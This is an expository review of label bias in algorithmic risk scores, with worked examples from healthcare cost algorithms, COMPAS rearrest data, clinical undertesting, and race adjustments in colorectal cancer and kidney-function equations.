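Replacing total cost with chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. Comparing 26.7% with the original tool's 17.7% would be misleading. The developer trained that tool on national data, so the two models differ in more than their labels.

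A developer could raise the share of Black patients to 26.7% by adding points to every Black patient's score, without getting any better at telling which of them were ill, so the rise is not itself evidence of a correction. Better evidence is that the selected patients' share of all active chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%. This test still favours the new label, since a model trained to predict chronic conditions ought to find more of them. An auditor should also check the new scores against something outside the label, such as blood tests.

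The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### What the new label still decides

Dropping cost as the label does not settle what "need" means. It could mean how ill patients are now, how ill they will be next year, or how much a programme would help them. Obermeyer and colleagues also consider avoidable cost a useful label, because care-management programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital.

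Suppose three patients compete for one place. Ana has seven conditions, but her doctors handle any flare-ups in ordinary appointments. Ben has severe heart failure and will probably go into hospital whatever anyone does. Carla has only diabetes and asthma, but both are poorly controlled, and a nurse could help her manage them.

| Patient | Conditions now | Conditions expected to flare up next year | Expected emergency and hospital costs | Hospital days the programme would prevent |
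|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | $2,000 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | $20,000 | 1 |
| Carla | 2 | 2 | $9,000 | 5 |
| Ranking | Ana, Ben, Carla | Ben, Ana, Carla | Ben, Carla, Ana | Carla, Ben, Ana |

Even if every number in the table were right, each of the four columns would rank the patients differently. If blood tests show that Ben has three undiagnosed conditions, moving him ahead of Ana in the first column is an accuracy-restoring correction. Switching to the last column, which puts Carla first, is a choice about the programme's purpose.

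Expected benefit is also the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Estimating it requires comparing similar patients who did and did not enrol, ideally after random assignment. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which is false for Ben and Carla. A hospital that selects patients by need to maximise benefit is using need as a proxy, and an auditor should ask what evidence supports that assumption.

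Measures of benefit can also cause problems. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, discusses a lung cancer model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Suppose screening lowers two people's risk of dying from cancer by one percentage point each. If one would live another 20 years and the other 15 if cancer didn't kill them, their expected gains are 0.20 and 0.15 years. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income, so a model like this can give them lower priority for the same reduction in risk.

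Coots and colleagues describe this as a risk of label bias, but the model may be perfectly accurate if its target is years of life gained. In that case, the objection is that years of life gained is the wrong basis for offering screening, and more accurate life tables would not resolve it.

### Diagnoses may not record illness equally

Even if everyone agrees that need means current illness, the new label may retain some of the old error because it counts only diagnosed conditions. In the hospital's data, Black patients were sicker but averaged fewer outpatient visits per year than white patients (4.31 compared with 4.94). Suppose doctors record 90% of white patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients'. An average of 3.6 recorded conditions would then correspond to 4 actual conditions in white patients and 4.5 in Black patients, so the new label would correct only part of the error.

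The count of chronic conditions could also err in the other direction, because Black patients had nearly twice as many emergency visits and more hospital stays, which give doctors more chances to record a condition. Mhasawade and colleagues treat the count as unbiased and acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy to identify a biased one.

### Combining several imperfect measures

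Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, try to avoid relying on any single label. They treat health as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that influences several things that people do record. They use eight indicators, including total cost, avoidable cost, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood tests for diabetes and kidney function. For each one, the model assumes roughly that:

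indicator = baseline + strength × health + random error

An indicator's strength is how closely it follows health. If several indicators rise and fall together, the model attributes their shared variation to health and the rest to error. It also learns to predict health from the previous year's records, and that prediction becomes the new score.

Boeschoten and colleagues tested this on the synthetic dataset that the 2019 study released in place of confidential patient records. They built a cost-based score that resembled the commercial one. Adjusting it for race only slightly reduced the difference in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score. When they replaced cost with latent health, the difference almost disappeared.

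This result depends on three strong assumptions: the relationships are linear, the errors follow a bell curve, and the indicators are related to one another only through health. The last assumption is doubtful here, because total cost includes avoidable cost, and a high blood sugar result can lead directly to a diabetes diagnosis.

The indicators must also measure health equally well in each group, unless the model allows for a difference. To check this, Boeschoten and colleagues added a term for race to each indicator's equation:

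indicator = baseline + strength × health + group difference + random error

At equal levels of estimated health, costs differed by about 22% between Black and white patients. (White patients cost more according to the text, though the caption to the table of estimates implies the opposite.) The number of chronic conditions also differed strongly by race, while avoidable cost and kidney test results differed little. The difference in chronic conditions weakens the main result. If equally healthy Black and white patients have different numbers of recorded conditions, equal numbers at the same score don't show that the patients are equally healthy.

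The model also cannot detect an error that all the indicators share. If every indicator understated Black patients' illness to the same degree, the data would look the same as if Black patients were healthier. The model can estimate the bias in one indicator only by treating the others as sound, so someone needs outside evidence that at least some of them are.

The method also uses race when training the model to predict health from past records, but then assigns everyone the same race when calculating the scores, a step unrelated to measurement. If Black patients are sicker than their other records suggest, the trained model captures that difference, but the scores omit it. An auditor should treat the change as a mixed adjustment, because combining the indicators may repair the label, but omitting a real difference in health requires a separate justification.

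### Screening labels with AEquity

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a more recent method that helps developers choose among labels before they build a full model. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers train the network on samples of different sizes from each group and track how its errors fall as the sample grows. From this curve they estimate how much data the network needs to learn the group's patterns. If two groups with the same label need very different amounts of data, the label may mean different things in each group.

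The test on the cost example used 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. When total cost defined who was at high risk, the values for the two groups differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, which means one group would need about 39% more data than the other. When chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was not statistically significant. Among low-risk patients, the difference was significant under every label, but smallest under chronic conditions.

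With a small sample, AEquity picked the same label as the 2019 study, which makes it a useful warning system. But it assumes that under a good label, high-risk patients from different groups will resemble each other, and they may not. In the hospital's data, uncomplicated diabetes was nearly three times as common among Black patients, while an underactive thyroid was almost twice as common among white patients. A perfect measure of illness could therefore select Black and white patients with different diseases. A label that understated Black patients' illness might select unusually sick Black patients who resembled the white patients more closely.

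The method also can't distinguish a label that measures the same outcome more accurately from one that measures a different outcome. Gulamali and colleagues applied it to a national health survey and found a smaller racial difference for death within five years (0.60) than for death within one year (1.00). By this measure, the five-year label was better. But the larger difference doesn't make the one-year records less accurate, and a doctor trying to identify patients in immediate danger still needs the one-year prediction. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that if AEquity finds a distorted label, developers need new gold-standard labels, which can be expensive to obtain.

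### When replacing cost is a correction

Replacing cost with a good measure of illness is an accuracy-restoring correction when judged against the target users already relied on. Health systems used the score to find patients with complex health needs, but it gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. This is an error whether or not one believes that the two groups should receive equal numbers of places. Researchers discovered the error through the racial gap, but the score would also understate the needs of a white patient who couldn't get to a clinic.

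The same replacement would be a mistake if an insurer used the score to set next year's budget, because the score would predict costs less accurately. In the experiment, the patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for those ranked highest by the cost model.

Whether a care programme should serve the sickest patients or save the most money is a policy choice. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's decision to predict cost "reasonable", since the programme aims partly to reduce spending. Their combined index reflects both goals. If it tracks illness better than the old score, it corrects that score as a measure of need, but the weight it still gives to cost needs a justification other than accuracy. A hospital that uses such an index should know how much weight cost receives and who chose that weight.

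*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) found a similar mismatch in four models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days, because readmissions also record the care people use, not the care they need. The checklist covers whether the label is an appropriate proxy for need and whether it was measured the same way for every group. The second check still matters after a developer has replaced the label.

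## Checking labels that cannot be verified: arrests and undiagnosed disease

Researchers could expose the flaw in the cost label because the hospital also held diagnoses and blood tests for the same patients. No comparable records exist for crime, because nobody records every offence a released defendant commits. Many diseases have an accurate test, but doctors order it for only some patients, and developers often label untested patients as healthy. Both labels therefore depend partly on where police look for crime and which patients doctors test. An auditor has to work out from partial evidence in which direction the records are wrong for each group, and how much of a proposed correction that evidence supports.

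### Rearrest and reoffending

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but the risk-scoring tool COMPAS predicts whether they will be rearrested. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had been rated high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's developer and other critics of the analysis replied that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Both findings were correct, and a tool generally can't meet both standards when rearrest rates differ between groups. But both sides counted rearrests, so neither showed how well the scores predict crime.

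*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. The calibration results support the claim about rearrest, but the claim about reoffending depends on how arrest relates to offending, which varies with the type of crime.

The evidence that arrests exaggerate a racial difference is strongest for drug offenses. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. But the surveys have errors of their own. The Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Racial Disparity in U.S. Drug Arrests* (1995) compared arrests from 1991 to 1993 with a national survey of drug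 use and found a disparity of 23 percentage points. Race-neutral factors accounted for 10 points, and the other 13 might reflect either policing or criminally active people being less willing to admit drug use.

Switching from arrests to crime reports doesn't necessarily help. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* describes Lum and Isaac's simulation of predictive policing in Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was about equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have sent police to places where they would target Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people. Lum explains in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the data came from the police department's crime reports.

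The error also changes with law and place. *Association of Racial Disparity of Cannabis Possession Arrests Among Adults and Youths* gives arrest rates for 43 states. In states that legalised cannabis, Black adults were arrested at 2.8 times the rate of white adults in 2008, and by 2019 both rates had fallen by more than 90%. In states that kept their laws, the ratio rose from 4.0 to 4.5. A correction for cannabis arrests that was right for one state in 2008 could therefore be badly wrong elsewhere or a decade later.

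### Violent crime

Many researchers trust arrests for violent crime more than other arrests, because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The files describe the offender even when no arrest followed, so the researchers could calculate how often police made an arrest.

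| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

These gaps run in the opposite direction from the drug evidence. For robbery and assault, these figures suggest that a developer would make violence scores less accurate by lowering them for Black defendants on the grounds that arrests exaggerate their offending.

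Geography explains much of the difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders. A race term fitted to the whole state would therefore raise the score of a Black defendant in Nashville because of arrest rates in Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons for low arrest rates where more offenders are Black: police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

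The data omit crimes that police never heard about, and some agencies may not report unsolved cases. The data also count most Hispanic people as white. An auditor also cannot treat these rates as the share of reoffenders whom police catch, because a person who offends repeatedly has several chances of arrest. If each robbery carries an independent 19% chance of arrest, someone who commits five robberies has a 65% chance of being arrested at least once. If the chance is 36% per robbery, that figure rises to 89%.

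A score that predicts any new arrest combines drug arrests with violent ones, so the errors from each may partly cancel out, and the evidence doesn't show which error is larger. The case for adjusting by offence is stronger. Police made an arrest in only about a quarter of reported rapes, whatever the offender's race, so rearrest rates can greatly understate how often sex offenders reoffend.

### Untested patients who count as healthy

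If a developer labels everyone without a test as healthy, a group can look healthier only because doctors tested fewer of its ill members.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups and "undertesting" for such a difference between people at the same risk. Neither necessarily produces label bias. Doctors may test a group less because fewer of its members are ill, and skipping tests on healthy people leaves their labels correct.

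Their simulations show when missed cases make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. If the groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, the model cannot distinguish them and ranks both equally well, though it still underestimates everyone's risk. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the gap in accuracy grew with the number of missed cases. When they undertested the lower-risk group, the two groups' AUCs differed by at most 0.01. Gaps also appeared when the disease presented differently in each group, as heart attacks can in women and men, but doctors chose whom to test by the signs typical of one group.

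Racial gaps in testing can be small. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) studied emergency visits at two US teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, 69.6% of white patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits included a blood count. Among visits matched on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%. The gap reversed for troponin, a marker of heart damage, which was tested at 17.2% of white patients' visits and 19.3% of Black patients' visits. The Michigan hospital showed similar patterns. These figures don't measure how many ill patients went untested, but they don't justify raising every predicted risk for Black patients by the same proportion.

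To count missed cases, researchers need results from people whom doctors had no reason to test. UK Biobank, a large British health study, took blood from every participant at enrolment. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. The records contained no diagnosis or treatment for 19% of people with blood values in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anaemia range. Models trained on recorded diagnoses detected 23–29% fewer unrecorded cases than models trained on the blood results.

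Anaemia was more likely to go unrecorded in the least deprived and white participants. Among people with anaemia-range values, 45% of the most deprived fifth had the condition on record, compared with 34% of the least deprived fifth. The same was true of 57% of non-white participants and 36% of white participants. Among people without a record at enrolment, the deprived and non-white groups also received a diagnosis or treatment sooner, and differences in severity did not explain this. A developer who assumed that disadvantage always hides disease, and so raised predicted anaemia risk for deprived patients, would have increased the error.

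Waiting for later diagnoses did not solve the problem of undiagnosed disease. Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models trained on four kinds of label. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting anaemia-range values at enrolment, because it had partly learned which patients doctors would diagnose.

Even the blood results are imperfect, because some values return to normal and the diabetes marker may run higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. Training the model on blood results instead of records raised the share of unrecorded non-white participants selected for diabetes testing from 26% to 74%. The share of that group's diabetes-range cases it found rose from 32% to 89%, but part of this gain may come from the marker's error differing between ethnic groups.

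### Using known prevalence

Most developers don't have a blood sample from everyone, so they know the results only for people whom somebody chose to test. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) uses outside facts to narrow the possible outcomes for untested people. The data cover 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those who had one were diagnosed with breast cancer.

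Treating the other 49% as healthy implies an overall cancer rate of about 1.5%, while assuming that they resemble the tested women implies 3%. National statistics suggested about 2%. For the total to reach 2%, the rate among untested women must be:

(0.02 − 0.51 × 0.03) / 0.49 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

This calculation gives only an average, and the full model has to estimate how risk varies among women. In this model, a woman's chance of being tested can depend on her risk, including signs a doctor can see that aren't in the data, and on other influences such as screening policy. The model holds overall prevalence at 2% and assumes that certain characteristics, though not race, deprivation, age or genetic risk, affect testing only through risk.

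Without the prevalence figure, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence. Few women in Britain have mammograms before 50, so the younger women who had them were at unusually high risk. Adding the figure produced a more plausible trend. The researchers could also check the predictions for some untested women who returned for a later visit. Among these women, cancer was 2.5 times as common in the fifth with the highest predicted risk as in the fifth with the lowest.

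The method is only as accurate as the outside figure it uses. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population, and national cancer statistics count diagnosed cases, so they also miss undiagnosed disease. A single overall rate can't show how the missing cases divide between groups. The model's estimates suggested that Black and Asian women received fewer tests than their risk warranted, but the uncertainty intervals included zero difference.

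*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) instead models how kidney disease progresses and how testing rates vary with characteristics such as ethnicity, sex and deprivation, then fills in outcomes that the records may have missed. This method relies on assumptions about progression and testing in place of the prevalence figure.

### When more information makes a score worse

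Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that under label bias, adding a feature that improves predictions of the label can worsen predictions of the target. Developers often take this risk by giving a model every available feature, expecting the useless ones to have no effect.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal populations and equal crime. In each, half the residents have an 80% chance of offending in any year and half have a 20% chance. Police arrest 80% of offenders in one and 20% in the other. The table shows what to expect next year from residents who were not arrested this year.

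| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of offending | 38% | 48% |
| Chance of arrest | 30% | 10% |
| Prediction from arrest record alone | 18% | 18% |
| Prediction from arrest record and neighbourhood | 30% | 10% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch most offenders. Among people with clean records, residents of the heavily policed area are therefore less likely to offend than residents of the lightly policed area, but more likely to be arrested. A model given the neighbourhood predicts arrest correctly on average but ranks the two groups in the wrong order for offending.

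The general result compares mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and true outcome:

error with the extra feature − error without it ≥ −2 × C

C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people who are alike on the other features. If C is negative, the extra feature must increase the error. A single feature with a linear effect on the prediction makes the score worse if, among people alike on the other features, it has opposite relationships with the label and the target, or is related to the label but not to the target. If the label differs from the target only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps.

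Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county to compare two models that predicted rearrest. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. True offending was unknown, so they simulated it under different assumptions. The simpler model did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the fuller model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to. The experiment can't show whether real courts should leave out neighbourhood, because that depends on how the true reoffending rates of these groups compare.

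They also returned to the synthetic care-management data. A cost model using 128 measures of current health selected more patients with at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, than a 150-feature cost model that also included demographics and past spending. Both results held regardless of the number of places.

Dropping neighbourhood is an accuracy-restoring correction if evidence shows that the condition holds. If the developer drops it because courts shouldn't judge people by where they live, the adjustment is value-imposing, and evidence about policing can't refute that reason. When the arrest rates are known, keeping neighbourhood can be more accurate than dropping it. In the example, dividing the fuller model's predictions by the arrest rates of 80% and 20% gives the true rates of 38% and 48%.

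### Combining several imperfect labels

An auditor who lacks a perfect label may have several flawed ones, such as arrests, victim reports and people's own accounts. Statisticians can sometimes estimate each label's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. For a yes-or-no outcome, three labels have eight possible combinations, which provide seven independent frequencies. That matches the number of unknowns, which are the true rate and each label's sensitivity and specificity. Two labels provide only three frequencies for five unknowns, which isn't enough.

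The calculation usually assumes that the labels' errors are independent once the truth is known. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) relax this for labels that language models assign to texts. They allow shared errors if observed features of the text, such as its difficulty, explain them. They also recommend using models from different families and use extra labels to test the assumption.

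Like the latent-health model, such a test can miss an error that all the labels share. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people offend, but half of them never come to police attention. Arrests, charges and police intelligence files each independently record 80% of the other 100 and never list an innocent person. The method would count only those 100 and estimate an offending rate of 10%, half the true rate. Adding a fourth police source that misses the same people would not reveal the error.

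An auditor should therefore prefer labels whose errors have different causes. Self-reports could reveal offenders unknown to the police, although some people will lie. When shared errors remain likely, a range is safer than a single estimate. Egami and Shin cite work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that calculates such a range from outside limits on the labels' accuracy, while allowing any dependence between the labels.

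### Finding where the ranking reverses

Sensitivity analysis measures how large the recording error would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose records show an event for 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and contain no false entries. Each group's true rate is its recorded rate divided by the share of its events that the records capture. The table gives A's true rate minus B's, in percentage points.

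| Share captured in A | 100% captured in B | 80% captured in B | 60% captured in B | 40% captured in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +10 | +5 | −3.3 | −20 |
| 80% | +17.5 | +12.5 | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| 60% | +30 | +25 | +16.7 | 0 |

The ranking reverses when the share of events captured in B is less than two-thirds of the share captured in A. If outside evidence shows that the records capture at least 70% of events in each group, A's true rate must be higher. If it shows only that they capture at least 60%, B's true rate could be anywhere from 30 points lower to 3.3 points higher than A's. False entries change the threshold. If the records capture every event in A but also wrongly list 5% of the A members who had no event, A's true rate is 26.3%, and B's is higher if the records capture less than 76% of B's events.

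In their COMPAS analysis, Fogliato and colleagues treated Black defendants' rearrests as a complete record of reoffending and asked what would follow if some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. If these hidden reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, COMPAS might no longer be calibrated for reoffending, depending on their scores. At 7%, it would fail the calibration test whatever their scores. At 12%, both groups would reoffend equally often, but for most possible distributions of the hidden reoffenders' scores, the racial gaps in error rates would be larger for reoffending than for rearrest.

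They also built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. The score could be well calibrated for reoffending if just 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Lowering white offenders' scores to match rearrest rates could therefore make them less accurate for reoffending. The evidence on robbery and assault suggests running the same analysis with the opposite assumption, that there are more hidden reoffenders among Black defendants. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces the COMPAS bounds, warns that sensitivity analysis built on unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security.

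A developer who picks one value from the range without outside evidence also picks an explanation for the gap. Raising B's rate from 20% to 30% while leaving A's unchanged assumes that the records omit a third of B's events and none of A's, while leaving both rates unchanged assumes that the records are complete. Both are factual assumptions that better measurement could refute, but the records don't support one over the other. If the developer chose 30% because equal rates seem fairer, or because underestimating B's risk would do more harm, the adjustment rests on a value judgement. A validation study showing that the records include all of A's events and 80–90% of B's would support raising B's rate only to between 22.2% and 25%.

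## Checking race and other group terms in clinical prediction

When doctors record one group's health less reliably than another's, developers can add a group term, which lets the model treat the groups differently. The most disputed group term in medicine is race, which many hospitals and professional bodies began removing from their formulas around 2020. Adding or removing a group term can either restore accuracy or impose a value. To tell which, an auditor needs to know what the term does inside the model and what outside evidence could check it.

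### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a model predicts cancer from a patient's family history and race, with each variable set to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

log odds of cancer = baseline + a × family history + b × Black + c × (family history × Black)

The odds are the chance of getting cancer divided by the chance of not getting it. The main effect, b, shifts the log odds by the same amount for every Black patient, so it can't change how the model ranks Black patients relative to each other. The interaction, c, changes how much weight the model gives to family history for Black patients, so it can change that ranking.

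If Black and white patients with the same recorded history get cancer at different rates, adding b and c makes the predictions more accurate. But a developer could instead choose b to bring a desired share of Black patients above a cut-off, which would need a different justification. Removing b corrects an error if b came from bad data, for instance if doctors had missed half of Black patients' cancers and the model had learned that their risk was low. If b was accurate, removing it makes the predictions less accurate, and the developer needs another reason, such as the view that doctors should not sort patients by race.

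### Family history and colorectal cancer

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested a main effect and an interaction together. The data covered 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, mostly recruited at community health centres in the southeastern US. About 69% were Black and the rest were white. None had colorectal cancer at the start, and within ten years 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the white participants developed it.

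Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2% against 4.4%). Among white participants of the same age, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of cancer of those who did not. Among Black participants this odds ratio was 0.98, so a reported history did not help predict cancer.

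Zink and colleagues then built two models using the inputs of a US government risk tool, such as age, sex, past screening and smoking. One left out race, and the other included it as a main effect and as an interaction with family history. The table gives each person's odds relative to a white participant with no reported family history, if all other inputs are the same.

| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
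|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race has to give a reported history the same weight for everyone, which is too little for white participants and too much for Black participants. It also treats the absence of a reported history as equally reassuring in both groups, though Zink and colleagues argue that it is less reassuring for Black patients, because the doctor may not have asked or the patient may not have known.

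The model without race predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among white participants, and adding race improved calibration in both groups. Discrimination barely changed, with the AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. The change within this group was expected to be small, because the main effect can't reorder people within a group and the interaction affects only the 6% of Black participants who reported a history. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would miss the improvement in calibration and conclude that race hardly mattered.

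With race in the model, Black people made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1% without it. The improved calibration is evidence of a correction, but the increase alone is not, just as it wasn't for the care-management models.

Zink and colleagues tested three other explanations. Race might stand in for something the model omits, so they added education, income and insurance to the model. People might misreport their family history in other ways, so the researchers treated "don't know" as a separate answer and then as a yes. Cancers might go unrecorded, so the researchers defined the outcome differently. The results held each time, and the researchers conclude that underreported family history is an important contributor.

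Missed histories are probably not the main explanation, however. If a true family history multiplied anyone's odds by 1.74 and white participants reported theirs perfectly, about half of the Black participants with no reported history would need to have one for missed histories alone to explain the 1.38 in the table. Zink and colleagues attribute that higher risk to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care. Missed histories also can't make reported ones uninformative, because people who correctly report a history would still be at higher risk than the rest. That would require false reports as well, a real difference in how much family history matters, or chance. The 95% confidence interval around 0.98 runs from 0.72 to 1.29.

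Whichever explanation is right, adding the race terms was an accuracy-restoring correction for this population, because it brought predictions of cancer within ten years closer to the observed rates in both groups. This assumes that doctors and registries did not miss many more cancers in one group than in the other. But the explanation matters to anyone who reuses the model. If a clinic starts taking careful family histories from everyone, the interaction could become wrong, just as a race term that compensates for faulty oximeters becomes wrong when a hospital replaces them.

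### Recurrence after cancer surgery

The evidence is less clear in Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. They predicted whether cancer would return within three years in 4,230 patients in southern California who had had colorectal cancer surgically removed. It returned in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other three racial and ethnic groups.

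A model that omitted race was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. Their calibration slope was 1.51 instead of the ideal 1, so the model predicted too little risk for those at high risk and too much for those at low risk. Adding race and letting its effect vary with cancer stage brought the slope to 1.09.

The table shows what happens if doctors closely monitor everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. Each cell gives the result without race, then with it. Net benefit is the recurrences the model finds minus a penalty for false alarms, expressed as a percentage of the best possible result. A 5% cut-off implies that one missed recurrence is as bad as 19 false alarms.

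| Patients | Recurrences missed | False alarms among patients without a recurrence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1%, 7.9% | 69.1%, 64.1% | 62.7%, 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3%, 7.0% | 65.0%, 74.9% | 72.5%, 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0%, 9.2% | 70.0%, 75.7% | 65.2%, 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0%, 1.6% | 64.4%, 81.9% | 65.7%, 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. Including race did reduce missed recurrences in all three minority groups, but it also gave Black patients many more false alarms, and their net benefit fell. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have had a higher net benefit (67.5%) than using either model.

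These differences are uncertain because the study included only 554 Black patients, about one in seven of whom had a recurrence. Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each group, which lowered the AUC in every group, probably because the groups were too small. The improved calibration suggests that adding race was a correction, but the evidence is much weaker than in Zink and colleagues' study.

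### Kidney function, where a measurement can check the term

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Researchers can measure this rate by giving a patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, but this is too laborious for routine care. Laboratories instead estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

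Black Americans have more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other Americans with the same measured kidney filtration rate. An equation published in 2009 therefore multiplied the estimated rate for Black patients by 1.159. For a 60-year-old man with 1.4 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre, it gives an estimate of 63 millilitres per minute (scaled to a standard body size) if he is Black and 54 if he isn't. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the rate stays below 60 for three months, so the multiplier could decide whether this man received a diagnosis.

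Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, give three reasons for removing race from the equations: race is a social category, not a biological one; a single term for all Black people ignores the diversity among them; and using it may contribute to racism in medicine. How researchers recorded race was also a problem. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes that for an earlier equation, study staff assigned each patient's race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

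Some hospitals dropped the multiplier, which gave Black patients the estimate already used for everyone else. Inker and colleagues refitted the equation without race, which changes everyone's estimate. With the new equation, the 60-year-old man gets an estimate of 58 whatever his race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a task force of two US kidney organisations weighed the options for ten months and recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt this 2021 equation.

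None of the reasons for removal shows that the multiplier made estimates less accurate. Inker and colleagues tested accuracy separately in 4,050 people with measured filtration, 579 of whom were Black. They also tested equations that use cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle. The table gives the median error of each equation.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
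|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C alone, no race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, no race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

The critics were partly right about the 2009 equation, which overestimated filtration more in Black participants than in others. But a smaller multiplier, of roughly 1.11, would have closed the gap by lowering Black participants' estimates by about 3 units. Dropping the multiplier entirely lowers them by about 11. It is therefore a mixed adjustment, because only about 30% of the change corrects a measured error.

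Refitting the equation left the typical error for Black participants about as large as before, but in the opposite direction, and made the error for everyone else much larger. The results are slightly more favorable for the share of estimates within 30% of measured filtration, which rose from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants but fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for others. Judged by measured filtration, the 2021 equation is not a correction overall, and the case for it rests mainly on objections to using race.

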